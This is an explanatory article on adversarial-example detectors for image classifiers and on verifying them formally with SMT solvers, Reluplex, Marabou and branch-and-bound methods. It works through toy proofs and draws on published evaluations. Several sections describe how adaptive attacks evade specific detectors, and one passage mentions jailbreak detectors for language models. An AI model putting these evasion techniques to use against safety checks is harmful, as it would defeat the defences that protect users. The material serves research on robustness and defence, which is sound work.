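# Evaluating adversarial attack detectors with formal verification

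## What are attack detectors, and what would it mean to verify one?

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a label such as "panda" or "stop sign" to a picture. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make the classifier mislabel it. An attack detector is a program that decides whether someone has tampered with an input, so that the system around it can refuse the input or hand it to a person. Researchers usually test a detector by running known attacks against it and counting how many it catches. Formal verification instead uses a program called a verifier, which tries to prove that a property holds for every input in some region or to find an input that breaks it. For a detector, the property of most interest is that no attack of a given size gets through, however the attacker made it.

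### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

The best-known illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then moved the pixel values up or down by 0.007, roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The altered picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the images.

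The perturbation budget, written ε, is 0.007 here. It is the largest change that the analyst assumes the attacker will make, measured by a stated distance. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) describes the usual distances. L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. L2 is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel.

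If an attacker brightens every pixel of a 28 by 28 greyscale image (784 pixels) by 0.002, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the L∞ distance from the original is 0.002 and the L2 distance is √(784 × 0.002²) = 0.056. If the attacker instead brightens only one pixel, by 0.056, the L2 distance is the same, but the L∞ distance is 0.056, which is 28 times larger than before. An L2 budget of 0.056 therefore allows both changes, while an L∞ budget of 0.002 allows only the first. Any guarantee holds only for a particular distance and budget, and both distances are imperfect measures of whether two images look the same to a person. For example, rotating a photograph of a panda by a few degrees exceeds almost any small pixel budget, but people would still recognise the panda.

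Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input by learned weights, adds learned constants and applies a simple function to each result. The most common function is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. The margin is the top score minus the runner-up's. If a handwritten digit scores 4.1 as a "3" and 3.6 as an "8", the runner-up, the network labels it "3" with a margin of 0.5. A Lipschitz constant bounds how much a network's output can change per unit of change in its input, which limits how quickly an attacker can shrink the margin. If the margin can shrink by at most 10 per unit, the attacker must move the input by at least 0.05 to change the label.

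Tiny changes are enough because they add up across pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues considered a weighted sum of n pixels, with weights of average size m. An attacker who raises each pixel with a positive weight by ε, and lowers each pixel with a negative weight by ε, increases the sum by ε × m × n. With ε = 0.002, m = 0.1 and 784 pixels, the increase is about 0.16. With a hundred times as many pixels, it is about 16, even though each pixel still changes by only 0.002.

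The same paper turned this idea into an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). FGSM computes the gradient of the network's error to find which direction of change in each pixel increases the error, then moves every pixel by ε in that direction in a single step: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ error). Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and pulling the image back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. FGSM takes little compute, but *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that it underestimates how vulnerable a network is. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), who established PGD as a benchmark in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, concede that one can never be certain that a given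 attack, PGD included, finds the worst input available.

### How detectors work

The most direct design is to train a second network to recognise attacks. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small network to one of the classifier's layers. It takes that layer's values as input and outputs the estimated probability that the image is adversarial. They first trained the classifier as usual and froze its weights. They then made one adversarial example from each training image and trained the small network to tell the clean images from the attacked ones.

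On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, this worked better than one might expect for changes that people cannot see. For every attack that reduced the classifier's accuracy to below 30%, the detector distinguished clean from attacked images with more than 80% accuracy. It worked best on a middle layer for FGSM and its many-step variants, and on a later layer for DeepFool, an attack that moves an image towards the nearest class boundary. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attack Detectors using Formal Verification Methods*, a master's thesis at Radboud University, Joosse (2021) attached simplified versions of this design to the raw image, to a hidden layer and to the final scores.

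Neural network detectors are easy to train but also easy to attack, because an attacker can follow the detector's gradient just as well as the classifier's. Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017) tried to remove that gradient in *SafetyNet*. SafetyNet reads the ReLU outputs in a late layer and converts each one to 0 or 1 by comparing it with a threshold. In Joosse's example, a threshold of 0.43 turns the values 0.2, 0, 0.6, 3.21 and 0.3 into the code 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. A support vector machine (SVM), an older kind of classifier, then compares this code with stored codes from clean and attacked images. A stored code that differs in k places gets a weight proportional to exp(−k/2σ²), where σ is a setting of the SVM. With σ = 1, this factor is 0.61 for a code that differs in one place and 0.007 for a code that differs in ten. If an image's code is far from all the stored ones, the attacker therefore gets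 almost no information about how to change the image.

Lu and colleagues added a second rule, which rejects an input if the classifier's second-highest confidence is too large a fraction of its highest. On CIFAR-10 they set the limit at a quarter. The rule rejected between 44% and 63% of the attacks they aimed at the classifier and detector together, and 7% of ordinary images.

Recent work still uses a second network. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, start from a copy of the classifier and train it on difficult attacks. The detector flags an input when the copy gives the original's chosen label a probability below a threshold. They set this threshold so that the detector wrongly flags about 5% of clean inputs. They call the copy a "verifier", but it is an ordinary neural network and does not produce proofs.

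Another family of detectors uses statistical tests on whole batches of inputs. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, tested whether a batch of suspect inputs and a batch of clean ones could come from the same distribution. They needed between 10 and 100 inputs for a confident answer. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, found that the test failed on CIFAR-10 against a stronger attack, even with 10,000 images. Newer tests need fewer inputs. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, report near-certain detection from batches of ten at an L∞ budget of 4/255, with a false-alarm rate that the user fixes in advance. Batch tests do not decide whether any single image is an attack, so the verification questions below do not apply to them directly.

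Finally, the classifier can detect attacks itself. An abstain class is an extra output that means "refuse this input". A digit classifier, for example, gets an eleventh score alongside the ten for the digits, and refuses the input whenever the eleventh is highest. Grosse and colleagues trained such an output on known attacks, and it caught more than 80% of them on two of three datasets. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023) use several abstain classes, reasoning that one may not suit every attack near an image. They flag an input if any abstain class has the highest score.

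### Missed attacks and false alarms

A detector can go wrong in two ways. A missed attack, or false negative, is an adversarial example that it lets through. A false alarm, or false positive, is an input that the classifier labels correctly but the detector flags. A confusion matrix is a table that counts both errors alongside both kinds of correct decision. Here are invented figures for three detectors, each facing 1,000 attacks and 1,000 clean images:

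| Detector | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms | Clean images passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plausible detector | 900 | 100 | 50 | 950 |
| Flags everything | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The detector that flags everything catches every attack, including attacks that nobody has invented yet, but it is useless because the system behind it never gets to process an image. The plausible detector has an accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, of 92.5%, compared with 50% for the other two. Accuracy favors the plausible detector here only because the table has as many attacks as clean images. If 100 inputs in 100,000 are attacks, the detector that flags nothing is 99.9% accurate, while the plausible one is about 95% accurate and raises 4,995 false alarms to catch 90 attacks. Any claim about detection therefore needs to include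 both error rates.

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, scores a system with one number, robust accuracy with detection. This is the share of images that meet two conditions. The system must label the clean image correctly without refusing it, and for every change within the budget it must either give the correct label or refuse. A system that refuses every image scores zero because it fails the first condition.

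### The two questions for a verifier

A confusion matrix describes only the attacks that somebody ran. Joosse proposed to start from clean images alone and put two questions to a verifier about each one. For an image x with true label y and a budget ε:

- Missed attack: is there an image x′ within ε of x that the classifier does not label y and the detector lets through?
- False alarm: is there an image x′ within ε of x that the classifier labels y and the detector flags?

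Neither question refers to a specific attack method such as FGSM or PGD. The detector then gets two scores, the share of test images with a missed attack nearby and the share with a false alarm nearby, and lower is better for both. A detector that flags everything gets a perfect score on missed attacks and the worst possible score on false alarms, since every correctly labelled image is itself a false alarm.

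The false-alarm question is stricter than Tramèr's definition. Suppose someone alters a picture of a 7 very slightly, the classifier still labels it "7", and the detector flags it. Joosse counts this as a false alarm. Under Tramèr's definition the detector has made no mistake, because it may always refuse an altered image. The stricter rule probably makes more sense if a camera's own noise can produce such small changes, since the refusals would then inconvenience honest users. The refusals do little harm if only an attacker would make those changes.

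Checking every image within the budget is infeasible. Even if each of the 784 pixels could take only its lowest or highest allowed value, there would be about 10²³⁶ combinations. A verifier reasons about the whole region at once, for example by translating the network, the detector and the question into a system of equations and inequalities for a solver. If the solver finds an image that satisfies the system, that image is a counterexample, a concrete input that violates the property being tested. Anyone can confirm it by running the classifier and the detector on it. If the solver proves that no such image exists, the detector misses no attack within ε of the original image, whatever method the attacker uses. Joosse notes that the result could still be wrong if the solver has a bug or the user specified the question incorrectly.

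How far one can rely on a verifier depends on whether it is sound and whether it is complete. A sound verifier never reports a false property as proved. A complete verifier, given enough time, always returns either a proof or a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "unknown" to everything is sound. Practical verifiers that are sound but incomplete overestimate the range of outputs the network can produce within the budget, and they answer "unknown" when the estimate is too loose to show whether the property holds. That answer may mean that an attack exists, or only that the estimate was poor. Complete verifiers avoid this ambiguity but need more computing time, sometimes so much that the user stops the run without an answer.

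### Testing a detector and building one for proof

Joosse's questions apply to a finished detector whose designers had no verifier in mind. Verifying the detector does not improve it. If the verifier finds missed attacks near most test images, the user has a well-founded reason not to trust the detector but still has nothing better to replace it with.

The alternative is to design the detector and the proof together, with the goal of certified detection, which is a proof that every successful attack within the budget gets flagged. Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter, in *Provably robust classification of adversarial examples with detection*, argue for this because adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, had broken most earlier detectors. They train a classifier and its detection together so that a verifier can establish how well the pair performs. Wong and Kolter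 (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, derive detection from a proof about the classifier alone. They compute an outer estimate of the internal values that a change within the budget could produce, and train the network to keep the worst case in that estimate harmless. On new inputs, their method is guaranteed to flag every adversarial example within the budget, but it may also flag some clean inputs, and its quality depends on how many of those it flags.

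## Why do detectors that pass their tests fail against new attacks?

A classifier may get a vast number of the altered images within the perturbation budget wrong, but an attack such as PGD returns only one of them. A detector that flags that one may still miss the others. The images that a particular attack returns also resemble one another, so a detector can score well by recognising traces of that attack instead of anything that all adversarial examples share.

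*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes two traces that attacks can leave in an image. PGD raises the classifier's error as far as it can, so its images tend to get the wrong label with abnormally high confidence. Other attacks look for the smallest change that works, so their images end up just past the boundary between two classes, where a little random noise often changes the label again. A detector that rejects images with either trace catches both kinds of attack. An attacker who knows this can look for an image with ordinary confidence at an ordinary distance from the boundary.

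### Adaptive attacks

An attacker who ignores the detector needs an image that is within the perturbation budget and that the classifier mislabels. An adaptive attacker also needs the detector to accept the image. When the detector is itself a neural network, the attacker can usually search for an image that meets both conditions at once by following the gradients of both the classifier and the detector. Fewer images fool both than fool the classifier alone, but tests on older attacks don't show whether any such images exist.

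*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) requires the attacker to design the attack after the defence is final, using full knowledge of it. If the designers then repair the defence, they need to test it against a new attack. The paper also recommends running several attacks and counting an image as safe only if all of them fail on it. If one attack succeeds on the first 50 of 100 images and another on the last 50, the defence protects none of the images, even though it would appear to protect half of them if tested against either attack alone.

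In *Playing it Safe*, Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) trained a classifier with an abstain class on attacks that had to cause a wrong label without making the classifier abstain. They then tested it against six such attacks together.

### Ten detectors in 2017

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers. They used CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and considered three kinds of attacker:

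- A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that there is a detector.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector it is and how its designers trained it, but not its learned weights or exact training data.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker knows everything, including the weights.

Even against the first attacker, six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had believed. Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than most of the designers had, one that searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. The detector that Metzen and colleagues attached to a classifier's inner layers caught 99% of simple attacks such as FGSM. Against the stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and also flagged 28% of clean images.

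The perfect-knowledge attacker defeated all ten. For several detectors, Carlini and Wagner measured how much further the attacker had to change an MNIST digit to get past the detector as well as the classifier:

| Detector | Mean L2 change needed on MNIST |
|---|---|
| None | 2.05 |
| Abstain class | 2.26 |
| Separate detector network | 2.31 |
| Randomised classifier | 3.68 |
| Density estimate | 3.81 |

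A change of 2.05 is equivalent to shifting every pixel by about 7% of the range from black to white, and a change of 3.81 to about 14%. People begin to notice something wrong with the digit at the larger change. The first two detectors therefore barely hindered the attacker, while the last two offered some protection on MNIST.

The density estimate measures how closely an image's values in the last hidden layer resemble those of training images with the same label. It failed on CIFAR-10, where the adversarial example scored as more typical than the original image in 80% of cases.

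The randomised classifier held up best. It switches off a random selection of units on each run and flags an image if the predictions vary too much between runs. The detector still caught 60% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. They traced this failure to how they had combined the two conditions into one objective. An attack with a better objective succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it needed a change about five times as large as before, though people still could not see it. If they had stopped after the first attack, they would have greatly overestimated the detector's robustness.

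Another detector, by Hendrycks and Gimpel, caught attacks on MNIST digits by relying on the images' black borders. It used principal component analysis, which describes each image as a weighted sum of patterns, ordered by how much the training images vary along them. The last patterns had much larger weights in attacked digits than in clean ones. Carlini and Wagner found that those patterns consisted almost entirely of border pixels, which are nearly always exactly black in MNIST. Ordinary attacks made these pixels very slightly brighter, and the detector picked this up. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10 photographs, which have no such border. Even on MNIST, an attacker could avoid detection by changing the image only along the earlier patterns. Success on MNIST alone is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on other datasets.

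### Better tests, same outcome

According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no new defences came with an adaptive test in 2017, but a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. They then attacked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, five of which included some form of detection, and substantially weakened all thirteen.

One of the five adds random noise to an image and checks how much the classifier's scores change. In its designers' tests, it caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues searched for altered images whose scores, with and without noise, matched those of an ordinary image from another class. These images fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught none of them, although it did flag some clean images.

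A related detector uses two checks. It rejects an image if noise changes the prediction, which suggests that the image is too close to a class boundary. It also rejects an image if an attack needs too many steps to change the label, which suggests that the image is too far from a boundary. The designers assumed that no adversarial example would pass both checks. Tramèr and colleagues found adversarial examples between these two extremes that passed both, and reduced the system's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% with no detections.

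The idea also failed for sound. A detector for speech recognition compares the transcript of part of a recording with the corresponding part of the full transcript. The new attack produced the attacker's chosen transcript and evaded the detector every time. It needed a median change of 46 on a scale of 65,536 sound levels, compared with 41 without the detector.

The most instructive case is probably a system with a separate detector for each class, trained on attacks. Tramèr and colleagues thought its designers had done everything right and expected it to resist their attacks. But the designers had tested it with a flawed adaptive attack, which tried to satisfy the detectors for all the wrong classes, although only the detector for the predicted class decides whether an image gets through. When Tramèr and colleagues corrected this, robust accuracy at a 5% false alarm rate fell from 30% to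 11% in one version and from 55% to 37% in another. The second version kept some robustness, but Tramèr and colleagues note that even their own figures are empirical estimates, since nobody has proved a bound for this system.

They also warn against reusing their attacks as a standard test, because for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that happens to stop it. An attack that broke an earlier detector is a useful sanity check on a new one, but passing that check proves little. In 2022 Tramèr re-examined published detector claims with a theorem instead of new attacks.

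### Testing the attack

When an adaptive attack fails, either the detector is robust or the attack is weak. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues devised a test to help tell which. They modify the defended network so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then check whether the attack can find it.

For each test image, the researchers keep every layer of the classifier except the last. They generate random altered versions of the image, typically 999 well inside the budget and one at its edge. They train a new last layer to put the original and the 999 in one class and the image at the edge in the other. If the new layer separates them perfectly, the image at the edge is a planted adversarial example. The researchers run the original attack on the modified network and record how often it finds a wrongly labelled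 image within the budget. An attack passes if it succeeds for at least 95% of test images. They also try random guessing, because an attack's success is evidence of its strength only if it does better than guessing.

For detectors, the test needs two parts. In the first, the researchers choose a planted image that the detector lets through, and the attack must find a wrongly labelled image that the detector does not flag. An attack that ignores the detector could still pass this part, because the detector may flag very little around the modified classifier. The second part therefore requires the attack to find a wrongly labelled image that the detector does flag. An attack that passes both parts is probably taking the detector into account.

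Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the published evaluations of thirteen defences. Eleven of the evaluations failed, including all three that involved detectors. Earlier attacks had already broken nine of the eleven defences, and they broke the other two, including a detector whose designers had reported 99% robust accuracy. The designers' attack had ignored the detector, and it scored 26% on the first part of the test and 63% on the second. A new attack that aimed to meet both conditions scored 99% and reduced robust accuracy to below 12%.

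The test can expose a weak attack, but passing it doesn't prove that an attack is strong. Two faulty evaluations passed. In one, the attack worked, but the evaluators had aimed it at the classifier's predicted label instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. In the other, the planted examples were so easy to find that random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time. A failed test means that the evaluation gives no reason to trust the defence, but it doesn't show that the defence is weak.

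### Detectors of 2025 and 2026

Recent designers mostly accept that they must attack their own detectors. Vashagh and Razavi-Far say that a credible evaluation must attack the detector directly. *GraphRectify* (2026) adapts a detector for one network to work on another, and its final test uses attacks on the classifier and detector together. The results are still mixed at best.

Rojas (2025), in *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection*, compared a new detector with three established ones. The new detector trains small "student" networks on clean images to imitate a larger "teacher" network, and treats disagreement between them as a sign of tampering. Rojas gave the attacker perfect knowledge and an L∞ budget of 0.1, about three times the usual 8/255, and allowed 10% false alarms. The outcome depended heavily on the images:

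| Images | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Failed against all four detectors |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | Succeeded about 20% of the time against the new detector, almost always against the other three |
| CIFAR-10 | Succeeded at a very high rate against all four |
| ImageNet (varied photographs) | Succeeded at a very high rate against all three detectors tested |

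The detectors' failures are more informative than their successes, because a stronger attack might have beaten the detectors that passed. Rojas ran the attack for only 20 steps to save computation, and acknowledges that more steps or new starting points might have helped the attacker. Strengthening an attack can make a large difference. For one of the thirteen defences they studied, Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy from 48% to 10% just by using larger steps and more of them.

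*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) presents a detector that looks for inconsistencies between a classifier's layers. At a 5% false alarm rate, the detector alone reached a robust accuracy of 21% to 23% under adaptive attack on images that the classifier labels correctly when clean. An additional component raised this to more than 93%. The increase could reflect real robustness, or the component could only make adversarial examples harder for the tested attacks to find. A planted-example test would help distinguish these explanations.

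The same doubt arises for defences against adversarial patches, printed patterns that an attacker places in a scene. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that adaptive attacks easily bypassed some of these defences but not others, partly because the others had complex or random components that made the attack hard to optimise. Designers have mistaken such difficulty for robustness before. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that seven of nine defences accepted at a 2018 conference only hid useful gradients from the attacker, and that Athalye and colleagues circumvented all seven. It concludes that no current defence satisfactorily combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness. Defences for language models show a similar pattern, according to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026).

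### Attackers who do not know the detector

Some researchers reply that it is unrealistic to assume an attacker has perfect knowledge. Rojas grants that attackers with partial knowledge may be more realistic, but still tests the case of perfect knowledge. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) studies detectors for jailbreaks, prompts written to get a language model to break its rules. It assumes an attacker who submits published jailbreaks without trying to evade the detector, and it explicitly excludes adaptive attackers.

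This assumption is reasonable if most attackers copy public methods and cannot learn from refusals. A detector that catches only those attackers can still be worth running. But its designers should test it against the strongest public attacks, since six of the ten detectors tested in 2017 performed poorly against an attacker who didn't know they existed.

Attackers can evade some detectors without knowing their weights. To imitate such a limited-knowledge attacker, Carlini and Wagner trained two copies of a system on separate halves of the data, attacked one copy and tried the resulting images on the other. Against the classifier with an abstain class, 98% of the images worked, the same share as without the defence. Against the detector of Metzen and colleagues, 84% worked, and making the changes to the images a further 28% larger raised this to 98%.

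The assumption also weakens when an attacker can keep trying, because each refusal reveals something about the detector. Stateful detectors counter this by looking for suspicious patterns across a series of queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that OARS, an adaptive attack on such detectors, got past a new one only by adding substantial noise. The paper argues that any adaptive attack would have to do the same, but this goes well beyond its evidence. OARS was made to bypass earlier stateful detectors, and an attack designed around the new detector's rules might need less noise.

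## How does a verifier search for an attack that the detector misses?

An adaptive attack follows gradients from one image to the next, so it can miss an adversarial example that lies off its path. A verifier avoids this by listing the conditions that the pixels of an undetected attack must meet and leaving the whole search to a solver.

### Solving a list of conditions

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula about, for instance, real numbers can be true. In the simple form that Joosse uses, the formula is a list of linear equations and inequalities that must all hold. One example has two unknowns and three lines:

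- x ≤ y + 2
- y ≥ 5
- y < 9

The list is satisfiable because x = 8 and y = 6 meet all three conditions. Adding a fourth condition, x ≥ 11, makes it unsatisfiable because the first and third conditions together require x to be below 11. Combining these two conditions rules out infinitely many values of x and y at once, and proofs about neural networks rely on the same kind of step.

When all the conditions are linear, solvers use a standard method called simplex. It starts from an assignment of values and repeatedly adjusts variables that are outside their allowed range. It stops when every variable is within its range, or when no adjustment can bring one of them into range.

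### Turning a network into conditions

In a trained network the weights are fixed numbers, so the weighted sum in each node is a linear equation. The ReLU that follows is piecewise linear, because its graph consists of two straight pieces that meet at a bend at zero. If a is the value before the ReLU and r the value after it, then either a ≥ 0 and r = a, or a ≤ 0 and r = 0.

Joosse uses the encoding from *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017). It gives each ReLU node two variables, one for its input a and one for its output r, and links them with the constraint r = ReLU(a). Each pixel and each output score needs one variable. Joosse's digit classifier has 784 pixels, one hidden layer of 32 ReLUs and ten output scores, so its encoding has 784 + 64 + 10 = 858 variables, 42 linear equations and 32 ReLU constraints.

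### The joint query

The first conditions keep the altered image within the perturbation budget. With an L∞ budget of 0.002, a pixel with original value p must stay between p − 0.002 and p + 0.002. Other distances are harder to express. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) handles L1, the sum of the absolute changes, by rewriting each absolute value |z| as 2 · ReLU(z) − z. This adds 784 ReLUs for an MNIST digit, and the queries usually took longer. L2 squares the changes, so it can't be written as a list of linear conditions.

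The encoding next lists the classifier's equations and ReLU constraints, followed by the detector's. Joosse connects the detector to the image, the hidden layer or the final scores by adding equations that set each detector input equal to the corresponding classifier variable. A detector network with ten ReLUs, connected to the hidden layer, adds only 22 variables once the shared ones are merged. Because of these connections, a single set of pixel values determines both the label and the detector's decision. If the verifier analysed the classifier and detector separately, it might combine the worst image for each, even when no single image fools both.

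The last conditions describe the detector's error. A detector network has two outputs, "adversarial" and "not adversarial", and for a missed attack the "not adversarial" output must be higher. A linear SVM is simpler to encode. It computes a weighted sum w · v + b of the values v that it reads, and flags the image if this is positive. Those values are already in the query, so the detector adds no variables and only one inequality: w · v + b ≤ 0 for a missed attack, or w · v + b > 0 for a false alarm.

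For a false alarm, the true class must outscore each of the nine others. Every constraint in one of Joosse's queries must hold, so these nine inequalities fit into a single query. For a missed attack, any one of the nine wrong classes can have the highest score. Because these are alternatives, Joosse makes nine copies of the query, one for each wrong class, and adds nine inequalities to each copy that make its class outscore all the others. A solution to any copy is a missed attack. To prove that there is none, the solver must show that all nine copies are unsatisfiable.

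Newer formats remove some of this work. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a query format, VNN-LIB, that accepts "or", so one query can cover all nine wrong classes. The older version of VNN-LIB assumed a single network, so users had to merge several networks into one file. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the merged file is not what people deploy. Their new version can declare several networks and refer to hidden layers, as a joint query for a classifier and its detector requires.

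### A toy case by hand

Take an "image" with two pixels, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.3, whose true class is A. The classifier has two ReLUs and two classes:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- score of A = h₂
- score of B = 2h₁

The detector is a linear SVM that takes the hidden layer as input and flags an image if h₁ − 0.1 > 0. For the original image, h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 0.3, so A wins by 0.3 to 0 and the detector accepts the image. An attack that the detector misses must satisfy 2h₁ > h₂, so that B wins, and h₁ ≤ 0.1, so that the detector accepts the image.

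An L∞ budget of 0.2 allows an attack that the detector misses. The attack leaves the first pixel unchanged and raises the second to 0.48. Then h₁ = 0.08 and h₂ = 0.12, so B has the higher score, 0.16 to 0.12. The detector accepts the input because 0.08 is below 0.1.

With a budget of 0.14, x₁ lies between 0.46 and 0.74, and x₂ between 0.16 and 0.44. An attacker can still fool the classifier. At (0.74, 0.44), B wins by 0.36 to 0.30, but h₁ is 0.18 and the detector flags the image. To prove that the detector catches every such attack, start with the second ReLU. Its input, x₁ − x₂, is at least 0.46 − 0.44 = 0.02, so it is always positive and h₂ = x₁ − x₂. The first ReLU's input ranges from −0.38 to 0.18, which leaves two cases:

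- **Input at or below zero.** Here h₁ = 0, so B scores 0 and A scores at least 0.02. The label is correct.
- **Input above zero.** Here h₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 1. For B to win, x₁ + 3x₂ must be greater than 2. For the detector to accept, x₁ + x₂ must be at most 1.1. Subtracting the second condition from the first gives 2x₂ > 0.9, so x₂ would have to be above 0.45. The budget allows at most 0.44.

The detector misses no attack at this budget. In the second case, some images fool the classifier and others get past the detector, but none does both, so the proof has to use the two conditions together.

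The same detector does raise a false alarm at this budget. At (0.74, 0.40), A wins 0.34 to 0.28, but h₁ is 0.14 and the detector flags the image.

The argument holds for every budget below 0.15, but just above 0.15 a missed attack appears. A verifier could find this threshold by binary search, repeating the query with larger or smaller budgets. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* does this for classifiers without a detector. Joosse instead fixes one budget, which needs far fewer queries per image.

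### How Reluplex and Marabou avoid most of the cases

Each ReLU has two linear pieces, so a query with n ReLUs can split into as many as 2ⁿ linear cases. Joosse's classifier and the ten-ReLU detector together have 42 ReLUs, which gives up to about 4.4 trillion cases. With a 64-ReLU detector, the total rises to 96 ReLUs and up to about 8 × 10²⁸ cases. Katz and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast on every query.

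Most queries are easier than the worst case. The toy example has two ReLUs and four possible cases, but the proof had to check only two because the pixel bounds kept the second ReLU's input from crossing zero. Small budgets help because they let fewer ReLU inputs cross zero.

Reluplex, the algorithm of Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex method. It temporarily allows a ReLU's input and output variables to violate the ReLU constraint, then repairs them, and it splits the ReLU into cases only as a last resort. Katz and colleagues use the example of a network with two ReLUs that returns any input between 0 and 1 unchanged, and the query is whether its output can be at least 0.5.

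1. All variables start at 0, and the solver raises the output to 0.5.
2. The equations then require one ReLU to output 0.5, although its input is still 0.
3. The solver repairs this by raising the ReLU's input to 0.5, which means that the network's input must be 0.5 as well.
4. The other ReLU now has an input of −0.5, and its output of 0 is already correct.

The solver has found an answer without considering any ReLU's two cases separately. If it has to repair the same ReLU five times, it splits that ReLU into its two cases and explores them one at a time. It also keeps tightening the bounds on every variable. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting about 10% of the ReLUs, the tighter bounds settled the rest. When a case leads to a contradiction, the solver works out which split caused it and can undo several splits at once.

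They compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries about aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. Reluplex answered all eight, each in 93 seconds or less. Within four hours, the best of the other solvers answered only three queries, and two of the solvers answered none. Similarly, when Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2020) put several classifiers into one query in *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles*, their encoding for Z3, a general SMT solver, worked only on small examples.

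Marabou, the open-source tool that Joosse used, grew out of Reluplex but now uses a different procedure by default, described in *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024). The procedure adds up how far each ReLU constraint is from holding and tries to reduce the total to zero. If that fails, it splits the ReLU that affects the total most.

### Branch and bound with linear bounds

Most leading verifiers now use branch and bound. They replace each ReLU that could be either active or inactive on the inputs being checked with a looser constraint that is easier to solve, and split the problem into smaller cases only if the constraints are too loose to give a proof.

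Suppose a ReLU's input a lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. The usual looser conditions on its output r are r ≥ 0, r ≥ a and r ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l). The upper bound is the straight line that joins the ReLU's values at l and u. Together the three conditions form a triangle that contains the ReLU's graph. If no point satisfies the looser conditions, no point satisfies the original ones, so the proof is valid.

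In the toy example with a budget of 0.14, the first ReLU has l = −0.38 and u = 0.18. For the image (0.55, 0.44), the ReLU's input is −0.01, so its true output is 0, but the triangle allows anything up to about 0.12. If h₁ were 0.1, B would have the higher score, 0.20 to 0.11, and the detector would accept the image. The looser problem therefore has a solution, but it is spurious because the real network gives h₁ = 0 and the correct label for this image. The verifier then splits the ReLU into the two cases of the hand proof and rules out both.

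Older verifiers of this kind ran a linear programming solver for each case, which is slow. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) calculates a bound directly. It works back from the output through the layers, replacing each unsettled ReLU with one straight line above it or one below it. This gives a linear function of the pixels that never exceeds the true output. The function's lowest value within the budget is easy to calculate, even for L2 budgets, which the list of linear conditions could not express. The lower line is r ≥ αa, and any slope α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can adjust α by gradient steps to find the best bound.

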